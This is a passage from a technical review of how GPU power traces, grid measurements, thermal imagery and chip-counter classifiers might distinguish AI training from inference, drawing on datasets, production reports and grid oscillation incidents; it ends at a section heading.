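LLM-PowerTrace, the dataset of Wang and colleagues, contains 1,788 fine-tuning runs and 405 serving runs, with a reading from each GPU every 100 ms. The main fine-tuning runs each used four identical GPUs (L40S, A100, H100 or H200). They covered models from 0.27 to 235 billion parameters and three methods: full fine-tuning, LoRA, and QLoRA, which applies LoRA to a model whose frozen weights are stored in 4 bits each. The serving runs used the serving program vLLM on one, two or four A100s, H100s or H200s. The dataset has no pretraining runs, so fine-tuning stands in for all training.

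Besides average power and its 5th and 95th percentiles, Wang and colleagues measure how fast power changes. The ramp over a time lag Δ is

R(t) = [P(t) − P(t − Δ)] / Δ

They report the 99th percentile of the absolute rate of change in power. With a lag of one second, a value of 55 W/s means that power changed faster than that only 1% of the time.

To measure regularity, they subtract the average power and split the rest of the trace into frequencies. If S<sub>k</sub> is the strength at frequency k, and K is the number of frequencies, the spectral entropy is

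H = −(Σ p<sub>k</sub> ln p<sub>k</sub>) / ln K, where p<sub>k</sub> = S<sub>k</sub> / Σ S<sub>j</sub>

H is 0 when a single frequency carries all the fluctuation and 1 when every frequency carries an equal share. For example, a minute of data at ten readings a second gives 300 frequencies. If ten of them shared all the fluctuation equally, H would be ln 10 / ln 300, or 0.40. A training run with one strong spectral line should have a low H.

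Spectral entropy measures how irregular the fluctuations in a power trace are but not how large they are, so an observer who uses entropy alone can mistake a nearly flat trace for an erratic one. In serving tests with 2,048-token prompts, H200s with a 700 W limit drew more than 681 W for 95% of the time. These traces had the highest entropy of any prompt length in the comparison because the little fluctuation that remained was irregular.

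The last measure, synchronisation, compares the ramp of a whole server with the ramps of its G GPUs:

Γ = R<sub>99</sub>(P<sub>1</sub> + … + P<sub>G</sub>) / [R<sub>99</sub>(P<sub>1</sub>) + … + R<sub>99</sub>(P<sub>G</sub>)]

Here R<sub>99</sub> is the 99th-percentile ramp. A value near 1 means the GPUs' steepest changes coincide and add up in full, while lower values mean they partly cancel.

### Checkpoints and batch turnover

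Each fine-tuning run begins with two periods of flat power draw, the first while the program starts and the second while it prepares the GPUs. Serving runs begin the same way, so the start of a power trace is a poor way to tell the two apart.

Once fine-tuning is under way, the default settings produce four forward-backward pairs per optimiser update and a checkpoint after every fourth update, so drops in power from saving appear often and regularly in these traces. In a large cluster, several minutes may pass between saves, so an inspector should expect far fewer drops than the dataset contains. In one comparison using Gemma 3 4B, saves took the most time in full fine-tuning and the least in QLoRA, which makes sense if the program saves only the small added weights in QLoRA.

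Serving also has a regular rhythm when a program keeps a fixed number of similar requests in progress. Wang and colleagues call the time from one group of requests to the next the batch-turnover period. It is close to the average time a request takes, so it lengthens with longer answers and shortens on faster hardware. With 32 requests in progress, Alibaba's Qwen3 models had these periods:

| Model | One A100 | One H200 | Four H200s |
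|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 7.4 s | 3.3 s | not tested |
| Qwen3-14B | 12.9 s | 5.2 s | 2.5 s |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4 s | 11.1 s | 4.2 s |

A period of 2.5 s corresponds to 0.4 Hz, which is within the range that Ko and Zhu assume for fine-tuning. Periods of 2.5 to 5.2 s are also within the 2 to 6 s range that Le Roux Tardif cites for training iterations. A regular rhythm at such a frequency therefore does not prove that a workload is training.

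The overlap is probably smaller in ordinary use. In the default tests, the software ignored the model's stop signal, so every answer was exactly 512 tokens long. Real answers vary in length, so requests that start together finish at different times, except in batch jobs where answers are nearly the same length, such as sorting documents into categories.

Turnover also looks different from a checkpoint. Under continuous load, a serving GPU alternates between prefill and decode without returning to idle, while a fine-tuning GPU drops close to its baseline during each save. Power can rise or fall at turnover. Four A100s serving Qwen3-14B drew a steady 1.15 kW between turnovers and about 400 W more at each one, while the power of a single H200 with 512-token prompts dipped.

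### Comparing fine-tuning with serving

Wang and colleagues chart fine-tuning and serving separately. They recorded instantaneous power for fine-tuning, but for serving they recorded a smoothed average, which weakens peaks shorter than a second. Serving therefore looks smoother partly because of how its power was logged. A classifier trained on the raw dataset might learn to recognise the type of reading instead of the workload.

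The problem may affect one of their more surprising results. The H200 had the steepest ramps of the four chips in fine-tuning, but the order reversed in serving, where the 99th-percentile ramp fell from 94 W/s on the A100 to 83 W/s on the H100 and 55 W/s on the H200. Yang and colleagues found that the ordinary power query covers 25 ms on an A100 but a full second on an H100. If the smoothed field in the serving data behaves the same way, the A100's steeper ramps are partly an effect of its sensor.

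Ramp rates are also hard to reproduce. Across three serving runs with the same settings, average power differed by no more than 0.7%, but ramp rates ranged from 52 to 61 W/s.

Spectral entropy does not separate the classes cleanly either, because it also depends on the chip. In both fine-tuning and serving, traces from the H100 and H200 were more regular than those from the A100. When the same two models were served on each chip, entropy fell from 0.79 on the A100 to 0.53 on the H100 and 0.41 on the H200, a drop of about two-fifths of the whole scale. Changing the fine-tuning method altered entropy only slightly.

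A group of GPUs serving a model can be more closely synchronised than a group fine-tuning one, so synchronisation is not a reliable sign of training. Serving software often splits each layer of a model across several GPUs, which then have to complete every step together. In 19 serving runs of this kind, Γ ranged from 0.76 to 1.01, with a median of 0.93. Power also rose and fell together across fine-tuning GPUs when each held a copy of the model, but when each held a different group of layers, the GPUs took turns and their power peaks were staggered.

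### Three workloads on the same servers

In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino and colleagues at the US National Laboratory of the Rockies compare the workloads more evenly. They ran training, fine-tuning and inference on the same type of server, with four H100s and two processors rated at a combined 3.52 kW, and logged power every 0.1 s with the same software. The log comes from NVML, so detail below a second is reliable only if the software read the instantaneous value.

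The fine-tuning runs applied LoRA to Llama 2 70B on 2 to 16 servers. After about three minutes of start-up, power fluctuated rapidly, with occasional quieter periods. Both the average power and its standard deviation grew in proportion to the number of servers. If the servers had fluctuated independently, the standard deviation would have grown only with the square root of that number, so the result supports the prediction that synchronised swings add in full, at least up to 64 GPUs. However, the standard deviation covers the whole run, so it also includes the start-up and other slow changes that all the servers share.

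The training workload was Stable Diffusion v2, an image generator with about 865 million parameters. On 16 servers, total power varied between roughly 12 and 48 kW, or 0.75 and 3 kW per server. The largest swings came when the program paused training to test the model by generating images, which takes many steps per image and does not update the weights.

For inference, they served Llama 3 70B on one server. When they submitted all the prompts at once, power rose with the number of prompts and levelled off at 2.8 kW from about 325 prompts. When prompts arrived over time, average power reached about 2.9 kW at fewer than 100 prompts a second. In three-minute tests at a constant rate, power levelled off near 2.8 kW at 25 prompts a second, apart from some sudden drops. A busy server did not show the pattern Vercellino and colleagues had described for inference, with short bursts of activity separated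 by idle or quiet periods.

They then used the measured traces to simulate a year in two data centres. The one for training and fine-tuning peaked at 73% of its rated power and the one for inference at 80%, or about 2.6 kW and 2.8 kW per server. This result doesn't show that inference generally draws more power, because the fine-tuning job processed only one example at a time on each GPU and kept part of its data in CPU memory, so the GPUs had to wait for transfers. Latif and colleagues, whose fine-tuning job kept the GPUs 93% busy, found power close to that of a stress test.

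### How much one kind of work can vary

A GPU under heavy load approaches its power limit whatever the type of work. Liang, Chung and colleagues (2026) found this in *GPU-to-Grid* for five language models serving requests on H100s. Power rose with batch size and then levelled off, at smaller batch sizes for larger models.

Wang and colleagues fitted a similar curve to 253 serving runs. For one GPU with 16-bit weights and an unrestricted clock, it is

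P = P<sub>0</sub> + S / (1 + e<sup>−z</sup>)

z = θ + 0.598 ln(N/8) + 0.749 ln(n/32) + 0.137 [ln(n/32)]² + 0.440 ln(L/512)

P<sub>0</sub> is the power a GPU draws with a model loaded but no requests, and S is the most that work can add to it. N is the number of parameters in use, in billions, n is the number of requests in progress, and L is the average length of the conversation so far, in tokens. θ is a constant that depends on the chip. The median error in average power was 2.7%.

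On an H200, P<sub>0</sub> is 120.9 W, S is 604 W and θ is 1.47. For a model with 8 billion parameters and an average length of 512 tokens, the formula gives about 500 W with one request in progress and 612 W with 32. The other 31 requests add only 112 W because reading the model's weights for one request already uses most of the GPU's maximum power. The formula is less accurate at high power, where its ceiling of 725 W exceeds the chip's 700 W limit.

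Fine-tuning levels off in a similar way. For QLoRA on H200s, the energy of one iteration in joules was approximately

E = 2,176 + 4.52F

where F is the number of operations in trillions. Once power has reached its plateau, a larger batch or model needs more energy but cannot draw it any faster, so the iteration takes longer. Average power then contains little information about the size of the job or whether it is training.

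The table compares the effect of changing one factor at a time within a type of work to the difference between types in Vercellino and colleagues' simulations.

| What changed | Where | Power before and after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size, 512 to 4,096 images | Training an image classifier, server with eight H100s | 4.68 to 6.26 kW | 1.3 |
| Requests in progress, 1 to 256 | Serving, average over three chip types | 373 to 573 W per GPU | 1.5 |
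| Model size, 8 to 32 billion parameters | Serving on two H200s | 0.91 to 1.17 kW | 1.3 |
| Weight precision, 16 to 4 bits | Serving on an H100 with a lowered power limit | 554 to 498 W | 0.9 |
| Chip, A100 to H200 | Serving models with 8 and 14 billion parameters | 353 to 625 W | 1.8 |
| Clock speed, 345 to 1,980 MHz (setting) | Serving on an H100 | 184 to 535 W | 2.9 |
| Type of work, training and fine-tuning to inference | Simulated peak per server with four H100s | 2.6 to 2.8 kW | 1.1 |

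Most of the differences within a type of work are larger than the difference between types. The last row depends on a few programs with particular settings, so another pair of jobs could easily reverse or widen the difference. This is a reason not to classify work by power level.

Lower precision affects timing more than the table suggests. With 4-bit weights, the turnover period in that test fell from 6.9 to 4.6 s, and the dips almost disappeared. In both fine-tuning and serving, mixture-of-experts models drew less power than dense models of similar total size.

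Some differences in power have nothing to do with the AI model. Some of the H100s that Wang and colleagues rented had a power limit of 525–599 W instead of 700 W. With a model loaded but no requests, H100s drew 77.8 W on one host and 126.3 W on others. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026), which tested H100s and H200s with limits from 200 to 700 W, found that changing the numbers in a calculation could change power by up to 100 W. The GPUs drew more power with random values than with constant ones because random values make more transistors switch. On an H200, a 100 W difference is nearly as large as the effect of going from one request to 32 in the formula above.

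### Rebuilding an inference trace from its operating states

A trace that varies this much may still be predictable to someone who knows the set-up. Wilkins and colleagues measured the power of servers with eight A100s or H100s every 250 ms and used the readings to build artificial traces. For each combination of chip, model and number of GPUs, they sorted the readings into operating states, each with its own average and spread. The best fit usually needed 8 to 12 states, from idle to full load, rather than one each for idle, prefill and decode.

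They then trained a small neural network to predict the sequence of states from the number of requests in progress. To create a trace, the program estimates when each request will start and finish, predicts the state at each moment, and draws a random power value from that state's range.

For dense models, the total energy of the artificial traces was typically within 5% of the measured value. The traces also scored above 0.96 out of 1 for how well they reproduced the measured relationship between power at one moment and the next. For Llama 3.1 70B on A100s, a simpler power model with one fixed level per phase had an energy error of 13.7% and a score of 0.56, compared with 6.1% and 0.99 for the power model with more states. The simpler model does not reproduce the intermediate power levels that occur when prefill and decode overlap.

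The method worked less well for mixture-of-experts models. On OpenAI's gpt-oss models, the energy error was about 11%, and the score for timing fell to 0.58 for the larger model and 0.21 for the smaller. The power draw of these models depends partly on which sub-networks process each token, and a count of requests doesn't include that information.

These results suggest a way for an inspector to test declared work. An operator who claims to be serving a particular model could provide a log of requests, and the inspector could check whether the power trace predicted from the log resembles the measured one. Wang and colleagues tested the prediction step on 27 replays of real request patterns and found a median correlation of 0.83 between predicted and measured second-by-second power. Neither group tested whether a training job could pass such a check. The inspector would also need to trust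 the log and the power readings.

### Is training steady and high, and inference low and bursty?

Some well-run training jobs draw close to the chip's maximum power. *Operating Multi-Node Full Fine-Tuning on NVIDIA B300* (2026) reports about 940–1,040 W per GPU during healthy computation, roughly 85–95% of the 1,100 W rating given in *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (2026). That range covers only the computing phase. During a deadlock, when all progress had stopped, power fell while the GPUs still reported 100% utilisation. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* also sampled these chips' power 20 times a second but published only averages, which hide any repeating pattern in the power draw.

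Inference power can be low and bursty, depending on when requests arrive. Wang and colleagues served Qwen3-32B on two H200s and replayed a steady and a bursty stretch of a real request log, using the same hardware, model and software settings for both. In the bursty stretch, the pair's power draw switched between about 280 W and 1.1 kW, and the 99th-percentile ramp was 738 W/s. In the steady stretch, both GPUs stayed near their limit with a few brief dips, and the 99th-percentile ramp was 35 W/s.

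Tests on H200s with requests arriving at random times showed a similar change. At up to half a request per second, power fell almost to idle between requests. At eight requests per second, power on a single GPU stayed above a threshold of 577 to 638 W, depending on the model, 95% of the time. An observer who associates high, steady power with training would probably misclassify these busy servers and the image-generation training run whose power swung between 12 and 48 kW.

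## Power observed in production clusters and on the grid

Operators know what their clusters are running, so their records can show whether patterns seen on a few chips still appear across thousands. They collect these records to protect transformers, generators and power supplies, and to decide how many servers a building can hold. They have not tested whether an outsider could identify a workload, so their reports give no detection or false-alarm rates. They also have more reason to publish a power trace when the load caused problems.

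### Training and inference clusters at Microsoft

An early comparison came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, where engineers wanted to fit more servers onto the power supply they already had. Patel, Choukse and colleagues (2023), in *POLCA*, estimated that clusters training language models left about 10% of their provisioned power (what the supply was built to deliver) unused at peak, and that inference clusters left about 20%. A year later, Patel, Choukse and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud*, lowered the training figure to 3% and put inference at 21%. They also measured how quickly power changed:

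| | Training | Interactive inference |
|---|---|---|
| Peak, as a share of provisioned power | 97% | 79% |
| Pattern | Coordinated swings every few seconds | Daily cycle with small short-term changes |
| Largest change within 2 s | 37.5% | 9% |
| Largest change within 40 s | Not given | 11.8% |

For a row of 40 eight-GPU A100 servers with a total rated power of 260 kW, 37.5% of that power would be 98 kW and 9% would be 23 kW. Inference power changed less than a third as much over 40 seconds as training power did over two seconds.

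The power draw of individual inference servers varied. In separate tests, GPU power typically reached or exceeded its rated maximum during prefill, at the start of each request. These spikes rarely coincide across a cluster, so total power stays fairly smooth.

This is good evidence that large-scale training and interactive serving look different in practice. It does not cover batch inference, which can draw power in a regular rhythm. The changes in the table are maxima, so they do not show how often training power changed that much. The row-level readings came every two seconds, too slowly to follow iterations shorter than four seconds, so the true swings may have been faster and larger.

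To examine single iterations, Patel and colleagues fine-tuned three models on one server, because they had too few GPUs for full-scale training. An iteration of RoBERTa, a small language model, lasted about a second. GPU power dipped slightly between the forward and backward passes, then fell to 75% of its rated maximum at the end of the iteration. At the same point, power fell to 50% for GPT-NeoX and to 20%, which is idle, for Flan-T5. Ko and Zhu's average drop of 80% for fine-tuning matches only the drop for Flan-T5.

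Patel and colleagues also describe an obstacle for cloud providers that want to monitor their customers. When a customer rents a virtual machine, the provider usually hands over direct control of the GPUs, including their fast power counters. The provider can still read GPU power through a separate management channel, but only every five seconds or more, or read the whole server's power every one to five seconds. The customer can therefore get much more frequent power readings than the provider.

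### Large training jobs on H100s

Choukse and colleagues published power readings from a large production training job on racks of H100 servers. Most of the fluctuation was between 0.2 and 3 Hz, and they report that swings in such jobs can reach tens of megawatts in one data centre. Chaudhary and colleagues took their range of swing times from the same paper, so their range does not independently confirm these readings.

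The power spectrum can have strong lines at multiples of a job's cadence, so a range as wide as 0.2–3 Hz does not mean that the cadence varied fifteenfold. Chaudhary and colleagues calculate that if computing takes up 80% of each iteration, the line at twice the cadence is 81% as strong as the line at the cadence itself. With some noise, an observer could easily mistake the former for the latter and conclude that iterations take half as long as they do.

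The frequencies matter to utilities because parts of the grid have natural frequencies, and a load that fluctuates at one of them can build up a large oscillation. Choukse and colleagues describe three ranges. Below about 1 Hz, whole regions joined by long transmission lines can swing against each other. Between about 1 and 2.5 Hz, generators in the same plant or neighbouring plants can swing against each other. From about 7 Hz to more than 100 Hz, the shafts of large turbines can twist back and forth until the metal fatigues. Utilities may therefore limit how fast a data centre's power rises or falls, how far it moves in the short term, and how much it fluctuates in a critical band such as 0.1–20 Hz.

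Choukse and colleagues also recommend a fast monitoring system that continuously checks the frequency spectrum of a data centre's power and slows the job, or disconnects circuits, if a dangerous oscillation appears. An operator who builds such a system for safety will have much of the equipment needed to look for training.

Uptime Institute's *Erratic power profiles of AI clusters* (2024) mentions several independent accounts of these swings from vendors and data-centre operators. In July 2026, Uptime Institute described large steps in power every few seconds during training, and steep drops at checkpoints, followed by sharp rises tens of seconds later.

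In *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads*, Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues (2026) expect inference to cause smaller power swings than training, because fewer servers work in step. Uptime Institute sees no similar pattern in inference. The expectation of smaller swings fits the laboratory results better, since the power draw of GPUs that share one model can also rise and fall together during inference.

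### How operators smooth the swings

Most remedies for these power swings resemble what other industries do with large, uneven loads. The simplest is filler computation. When a GPU's activity drops, a second program runs unneeded matrix multiplications on it, then stops when the training job resumes. Microsoft's version, Firefly, could hold a GPU at its full rated power and slowed training by less than 5%. However, it wasted energy, took up processor capacity, and needed close cooperation between the cloud company and its customer.

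Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes a similar program that reacts within about five milliseconds. It has to react quickly to catch the dip in power and to stop before it delays the training job.

NVIDIA has built some power smoothing into the chip. On its GB200 systems, an operator can limit how fast power rises and falls, set a minimum level while work is running, and choose how long a GPU stays at that level after work stops. Limiting how fast power changes gives the grid time to adapt, since power stations can take from one to 90 minutes to respond to a surge in demand, according to NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI*.

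Choukse and colleagues simulated the GB200 feature on their H100 trace. With the minimum set to 90% of rated power, the highest setting available, the job used 10.5% more energy. Power could still fluctuate by 20% of the rating, because GPUs can briefly reach 110%, so a 100 MW job could not meet a utility's 10 MW limit on fluctuation with this feature alone.

Energy storage avoids the waste by charging when the GPUs draw little power and discharging when they draw a lot. NVIDIA's newer GB300 power supplies contain capacitors that hold 65 joules per GPU. When NVIDIA trained a language model on a rack with these supplies, peak demand from the grid was 30% lower and the rapid fluctuations largely disappeared.

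A short calculation shows why storage of this size works best on fast swings. Suppose that power swings by ΔP, that each iteration lasts T seconds, and that the high phase takes up a fraction d of it. To hold the input at its average, the store must supply (1 − d)ΔP for dT seconds, which requires

E = d(1 − d) · ΔP · T

For a GPU whose power swings by 600 W and which computes for 80% of each iteration, the storage needed to flatten the swing, E, is 96 J if the iteration lasts one second and 480 J if it lasts five. A 65 J store could flatten the swing only for iterations shorter than about 0.7 s. On longer iterations, it would soften the edges of the swing but run out partway through. Choukse and colleagues likewise find high frequencies easier to filter than low ones.

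They prefer to put this storage in the rack, where it also protects the equipment between the rack and the grid. For the largest sites, they suggest adding batteries for the whole facility. These batteries can hold far more energy but do not protect the wiring on the data-centre side.

These methods weaken different parts of a training signature:

| Method | Mainly weakens | Mainly leaves |
|---|---|---|
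| Filler computation | Drops during communication and checkpoints | High average power |
| Ramp limits and a minimum level in the GPU | Deep drops, sudden starts and stops | Fluctuation inside the permitted range |
| Capacitors in the power supply | Fast edges and short iterations | Long drops, and the current into each chip |
| Site batteries | Slower swings, as the grid sees them | Everything on the data-centre side |

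An observer's reading therefore depends as much on where they measure as on whether the operator smooths the power. NVIDIA designed its racks to tolerate fluctuations internally and to smooth only the power they take in. A probe on an accelerator's own supply cable could record the full swing while a meter outside the rack recorded very little of it. Filler computation and minimum power levels change the chip's own power draw, so they affect both measurements.

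A smooth, high trace could therefore come from either training or busy inference. Smoothing does not flatten every trace, however. A remaining range of 20% across 10,000 synchronised GPUs rated at 700 W could still be as much as 1.4 MW.

### How common smoothing is in 2026

Smoothing has moved from research into products and daily operation, but it is unclear how many clusters use it. NVIDIA includes it in the GB300 and has said the new power supplies will also come to the GB200. Oracle has adopted several methods and tested its software on real training jobs. Microsoft developed the GB200 feature with NVIDIA. In an October 2025 post about the work of Choukse and colleagues, Microsoft announced plans for common industry standards as part of a collaboration begun with Google and Meta.

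Operators whose equipment has built-in power smoothing may not use it all the time. The GB200 version has a limited life and tracks its own wear. Choukse and colleagues call its expected life reasonable compared with the usual five years for a GPU, but Oracle puts it at one to two years, depending on use, and does not consider the feature a practical long-term solution. Oracle also says that the industry has no single standard solution. Operators of older clusters without built-in smoothing can use software or cap GPU power, which reduces the swing by lowering the peaks while usually leaving the troughs unchanged.

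An inspector in 2026 should therefore expect some sites to show the full periodic power swings of training and others to show very little of them. Stricter grid rules would lead more sites to smooth their power draw.

### Oscillations recorded on the grid

On the grid, the best-documented case comes from Dominion Energy, a utility in Virginia. In July 2025, a line near a 100 MW data centre went out of service, and the power on another line began to swing by 10–15 MW, setting off overload alarms. Operators suspected that losing the line had destabilised the local grid, as had happened before, but Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues (2026) found a different cause in *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior*.

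The frequency spectrum had a peak at 0.4 Hz and further peaks at its multiples. The researchers compared the size of these peaks on several lines and narrowed the source to one of the two connections that feed the data centre. They then checked whether changes in the data centre's power led to changes in voltage or followed them, and concluded that the data centre was driving the swings.

A full day of data showed that the line outage had not caused the power swings. The data centre had produced the same rhythm earlier that day, paused shortly before the line went out, and then resumed. The outage had only redirected the data centre's power onto a single line, where the swings were easier to see. Four nearby gas-turbine generators showed no meaningful response, because the rest of the network had spread the swings thinly over many lines.

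Mishra and colleagues then examined about a year of readings, starting when the data centre was first connected. The main rhythm from June to early September 2024 was 0.7 Hz, and it did not return after that. The most common rhythm over the year was 0.2 Hz, and the 0.4 Hz rhythm first appeared almost a year after connection. Each pattern lasted at least several days. The 0.2 Hz peaks drifted continuously in December 2024 but stayed fixed in 2025.

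These rhythms have periods of about 1.4, 2.5 and 5 seconds, all plausible for training iterations. A new training job or a different batch size could explain the change from one pattern to another. But groups of similar inference requests can also finish and be replaced every 2.5 to 5 seconds. Mishra and colleagues traced the oscillation as far as a building's power connection, but they do not identify the workload inside. They consider conversations with data-centre customers useful but impossible to scale up.

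Other events are even harder to connect with AI. *Reliability Issues Observed with Large Loads* (Yazdanpanah, 2025) describes two from ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid. One site's power oscillated by about 40 MW in July 2024, and in October 2024 an oscillation at about 23 Hz reached 50 MW from peak to trough. ERCOT reproduced the second event in a detailed simulation but could only speculate about its cause. More than 90% of the large loads that ERCOT had approved or connected were data centres or cryptocurrency mines, so even the type of business behind these events is uncertain.

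An oscillation at 23 Hz is far too fast to come from the iterations of a large training job, but it does not rule out AI, because Krajacic and colleagues mention fluctuations of 5–30 Hz within the computing phase of training. Power electronics could also be the cause. *Understanding the Inception of 14.7 Hz Oscillations Emerging from a Data Center* (2025) attributes another Dominion event to controllers in a data centre that reacted badly to a weakened grid. Zhao and Zhao (2026) still describe the mechanism of the 14.7 Hz oscillation as unclear, but neither paper's account depends on what the computers were calculating.

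The 1 Hz grid oscillation in Ko and Zhu's paper came from a simulation, and the grid effects that Chaudhary and Krajacic and their colleagues describe are also calculated. None of the field investigations at Dominion or ERCOT tied an oscillation to a named AI workload.

Slow oscillations on the grid can also come from sources other than data centres. In 2019, a faulty generating unit in Florida produced a 200 MW oscillation at 0.25 Hz that lasted 18 minutes and reached New England at 50 MW. Arc furnaces, smelters and particle accelerators have caused similar problems. An analyst who finds a 0.25 Hz oscillation must therefore locate its source before asking whether training caused it.

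The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) issued an alert on large computing loads in May 2026. According to its *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026), NERC had observed "significant oscillations that occur in seconds" and customers suddenly shedding large loads. In the alert, NERC (2026) does not separate the risk by workload, but groups AI training with cryptocurrency mining and traditional data-centre work.

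In the alert, NERC asks grid companies to take seven actions, including better monitoring, but they face no penalty for not complying, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026). Binding rules may follow. Behr (2026) reported in *AI power demand creates ‘high likelihood, high impact’ grid risks* that NERC was preparing standards for the largest AI computing sites and hoped to approve them by the end of the year.

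### What grid instruments can see

The grid's most common fast instruments are phasor measurement units (PMUs), which report the size and timing of the alternating voltage and current, typically 30 or 60 times a second. *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues, 2026), a study for the US Department of Energy, found PMUs very effective for oscillations of about 0.1–2 Hz, a range that covers most reported training cadences.

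The filters inside a PMU can make higher-frequency oscillations look much smaller than they are. A PMU that reports 30 times a second also cannot correctly represent anything above 15 Hz, so it would record the 23 Hz oscillation in Texas, if at all, as 7 Hz. Instruments that record the whole electrical waveform avoid both problems but produce so much data that Chatterjee and colleagues suggest analysing it at the substation and sending only a summary.

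Some of Dominion's engineers are more optimistic about PMUs. Mishra, Vanfretti and colleagues (2026), in *Does Synchrophasor Attenuation Preclude Detection of High-Frequency Oscillations?*, prove that two common detection methods lose little of their ability to detect an oscillation when the filters weaken it. The two findings are compatible because detecting an oscillation is easier than measuring its true size. An analyst looking for a training rhythm mostly needs the frequency, while a utility that must enforce a limit in megawatts needs the size.

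The size of a power swing is a poor guide to its source when measured far from the data centre. In the two-region grid model of Chaudhary and colleagues, a training job whose power cycles match the grid's natural oscillation frequency causes swings on the line between the regions that are larger than the job's own, by a factor of about 3 to 11 for the damping values they tested. Krajacic and colleagues show that the effects of two data centres can add up or partly cancel, depending on their locations and the timing of their power cycles. A remote measurement could therefore reveal the frequency of a job's power cycles without revealing how many accelerators produced them.

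### Utility readings every 5 to 15 minutes

Utilities also record power use much less often. According to Choukse and colleagues, they compare planned with actual use every 5 to 15 minutes. Averaging over five minutes reduces a 1 Hz swing to at most about 0.1% of its original size, so a 20 MW swing would appear as about 20 kW or less.

Checkpoints are only slightly easier to detect in averaged power data. If power drops by 80 MW for 30 seconds, a five-minute average falls by 8 MW and a 15-minute average by 2.7 MW. An isolated drop might be noticeable, but a cluster that saves checkpoints every few minutes has similar drops in every interval, so they all have a slightly lower average.

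The level of power, its daily cycle, and large starts and stops remain visible. The level gives a rough idea of scale. At about 10 kW for a server with eight H100s, a site that averages 70 MW could be running about 55,000 GPUs near full power, or fewer after accounting for cooling. That would help someone judge whether a site could carry out a very large training run, but not whether it is doing so.

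The daily cycle is a better clue to the type of work, because demand for interactive inference follows its users' activity. A site whose power stays flat for weeks is a better candidate for training than one that peaks every afternoon. But cryptocurrency mining and batch inference with a long queue can also draw flat power. A site that trains some models and serves others may show a daily cycle from the serving alone. Cooling power also changes slowly, and on hot afternoons it could give even a steady training run something like a daily cycle.

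Starts and stops are equally ambiguous. A jump of tens of megawatts that lasts three weeks and ends suddenly would fit a training run, but electrical disturbances can also cause power to drop. In July 2024, an ordinary fault on a transmission line in Northern Virginia caused data centres at 25 to 30 substations to switch away from the grid, and grid demand fell by 1,500 MW. ERCOT has seen some large loads cut their power by 10% and others by as much as 40% after the same voltage dip. Before treating a sudden drop as the end of a run, an analyst would need to check for a grid fault at that moment.

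### Satellite and thermal images

Ordinary satellite photographs can show new buildings, substations, cooling equipment and backup generators, which help an analyst estimate how much power a site could use and when it might open. They may also reveal a data centre whose electricity records are unavailable, or one that generates its own power and so barely appears in the utility's data.

Thermal images are more direct evidence of activity, because computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat. Warm cooling equipment suggests that a site is running, and a series of images might show that a hall has started up or gone idle. Estimating megawatts from temperature is much harder, since wind, weather and the type of cooling all affect the result. Heat also takes time to pass through water, air and machinery, which blurs the rise and fall of individual iterations before a camera could record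 them. Training and inference at the same average power would release the same heat, so a thermal image could help establish when a site was busy but would give little sign of which kind of work it was doing.

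## Classifiers that read the chip's own counters

An accelerator's own counters give more detail than a utility meter or a thermal image, because they report memory use, utilisation and clock speed as well as power. Researchers use these readings to build classifiers, which learn from labelled examples how to label new ones. Some earlier classifiers were built to recognise scientific programs from power or current alone.

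### From scientific programs to neural networks

In *Catch Me If You Can* (2020), Copos and Peisert wanted to detect misuse of publicly funded computers, as in a 2014 case where researchers mined cryptocurrency on one. Between 2015 and 2017, they recorded the current into a rack of 36 CPU servers 120 times a second while the servers ran scientific benchmark programs. They split each recording into two-second windows and summarised each window with 24 numbers, or features, such as its peak level or strongest frequencies. They then trained a random forest to identify the program from these features.

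A random forest is a collection of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features, such as whether the peak is above a certain level, until it reaches a label. The algorithm builds each tree from a different random sample of the examples and selects each test from a random subset of the features. The trees therefore tend to make different mistakes, and the forest outputs the label that most of them reach.

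With one program running at a time, the forest recognised three of ten programs perfectly and three others with F1 scores of 0.89 to 0.95. It did badly on programs whose current showed no clear pattern, and for one of them it found only 3% of the examples. For a program that sorts integers, recall was 100% but precision was 17%, because the forest also gave that label to examples of most other programs. Copos and Peisert also added recordings together to imitate a busy rack. Precision fell more than recall, but some of the heaviest programs remained easy to recognise with ten others running.

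In *Recognizing HPC Workloads Based on Power Draw Signatures*, Köhler, Wenzel and colleagues (2021) classified programs by their power draw on a single IBM server, using external meters that took 200 readings a second. Their classifier gave each new recording the label of the most similar known recordings. Its macro-F1 was 98% for shared-memory parallel programs and 85% for message-passing versions. They wanted to identify the kind of job running so that a scheduler could match power demand to the electricity available.

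This research began to cover AI workloads with data from an MIT cluster with two NVIDIA V100 GPUs per server. Samsi, Weiss and colleagues (2021) published the cluster's logs in *The MIT Supercloud Dataset* to help others improve scheduling, predict failures and spot policy breaches. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) then labelled 3,430 jobs that each trained a known neural network. The networks were 26 variants from ten families, including ResNet for images and BERT for text.

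Tang and colleagues gave their classifiers one minute of data from each GPU, with about nine readings a second of power, two kinds of utilisation, two temperatures, and free and used memory. A random forest identified the network correctly 93% of the time from a minute in the middle of the job. No method did better than about 83% from the first minute, perhaps because loading and preparing data looks much the same for every network. In *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques for Downstream Machine Learning*, Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022) summarised the whole job instead of one minute and raised accuracy to just over 95%.

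That figure may somewhat overstate the classifier's performance. Weiss and colleagues randomly split 19,481 GPU recordings from the 3,430 jobs into training and test sets. Recordings from two GPUs working on the same job could therefore end up in different sets, in which case the classifier would have trained on a near-copy of a test example.

All these researchers tested whether a classifier could identify which program from a known list was running. None tested whether it could recognise a program that was not on the list, or whether it would still work if a user tried to mislead it. Every labelled job in the MIT data was AI training, so the data cannot show whether training looks different from inference. They also cannot support the claim, which Rahman and Tajdari attribute to Tang and colleagues, that classifiers can tell AI from other computing.

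### A detector for training

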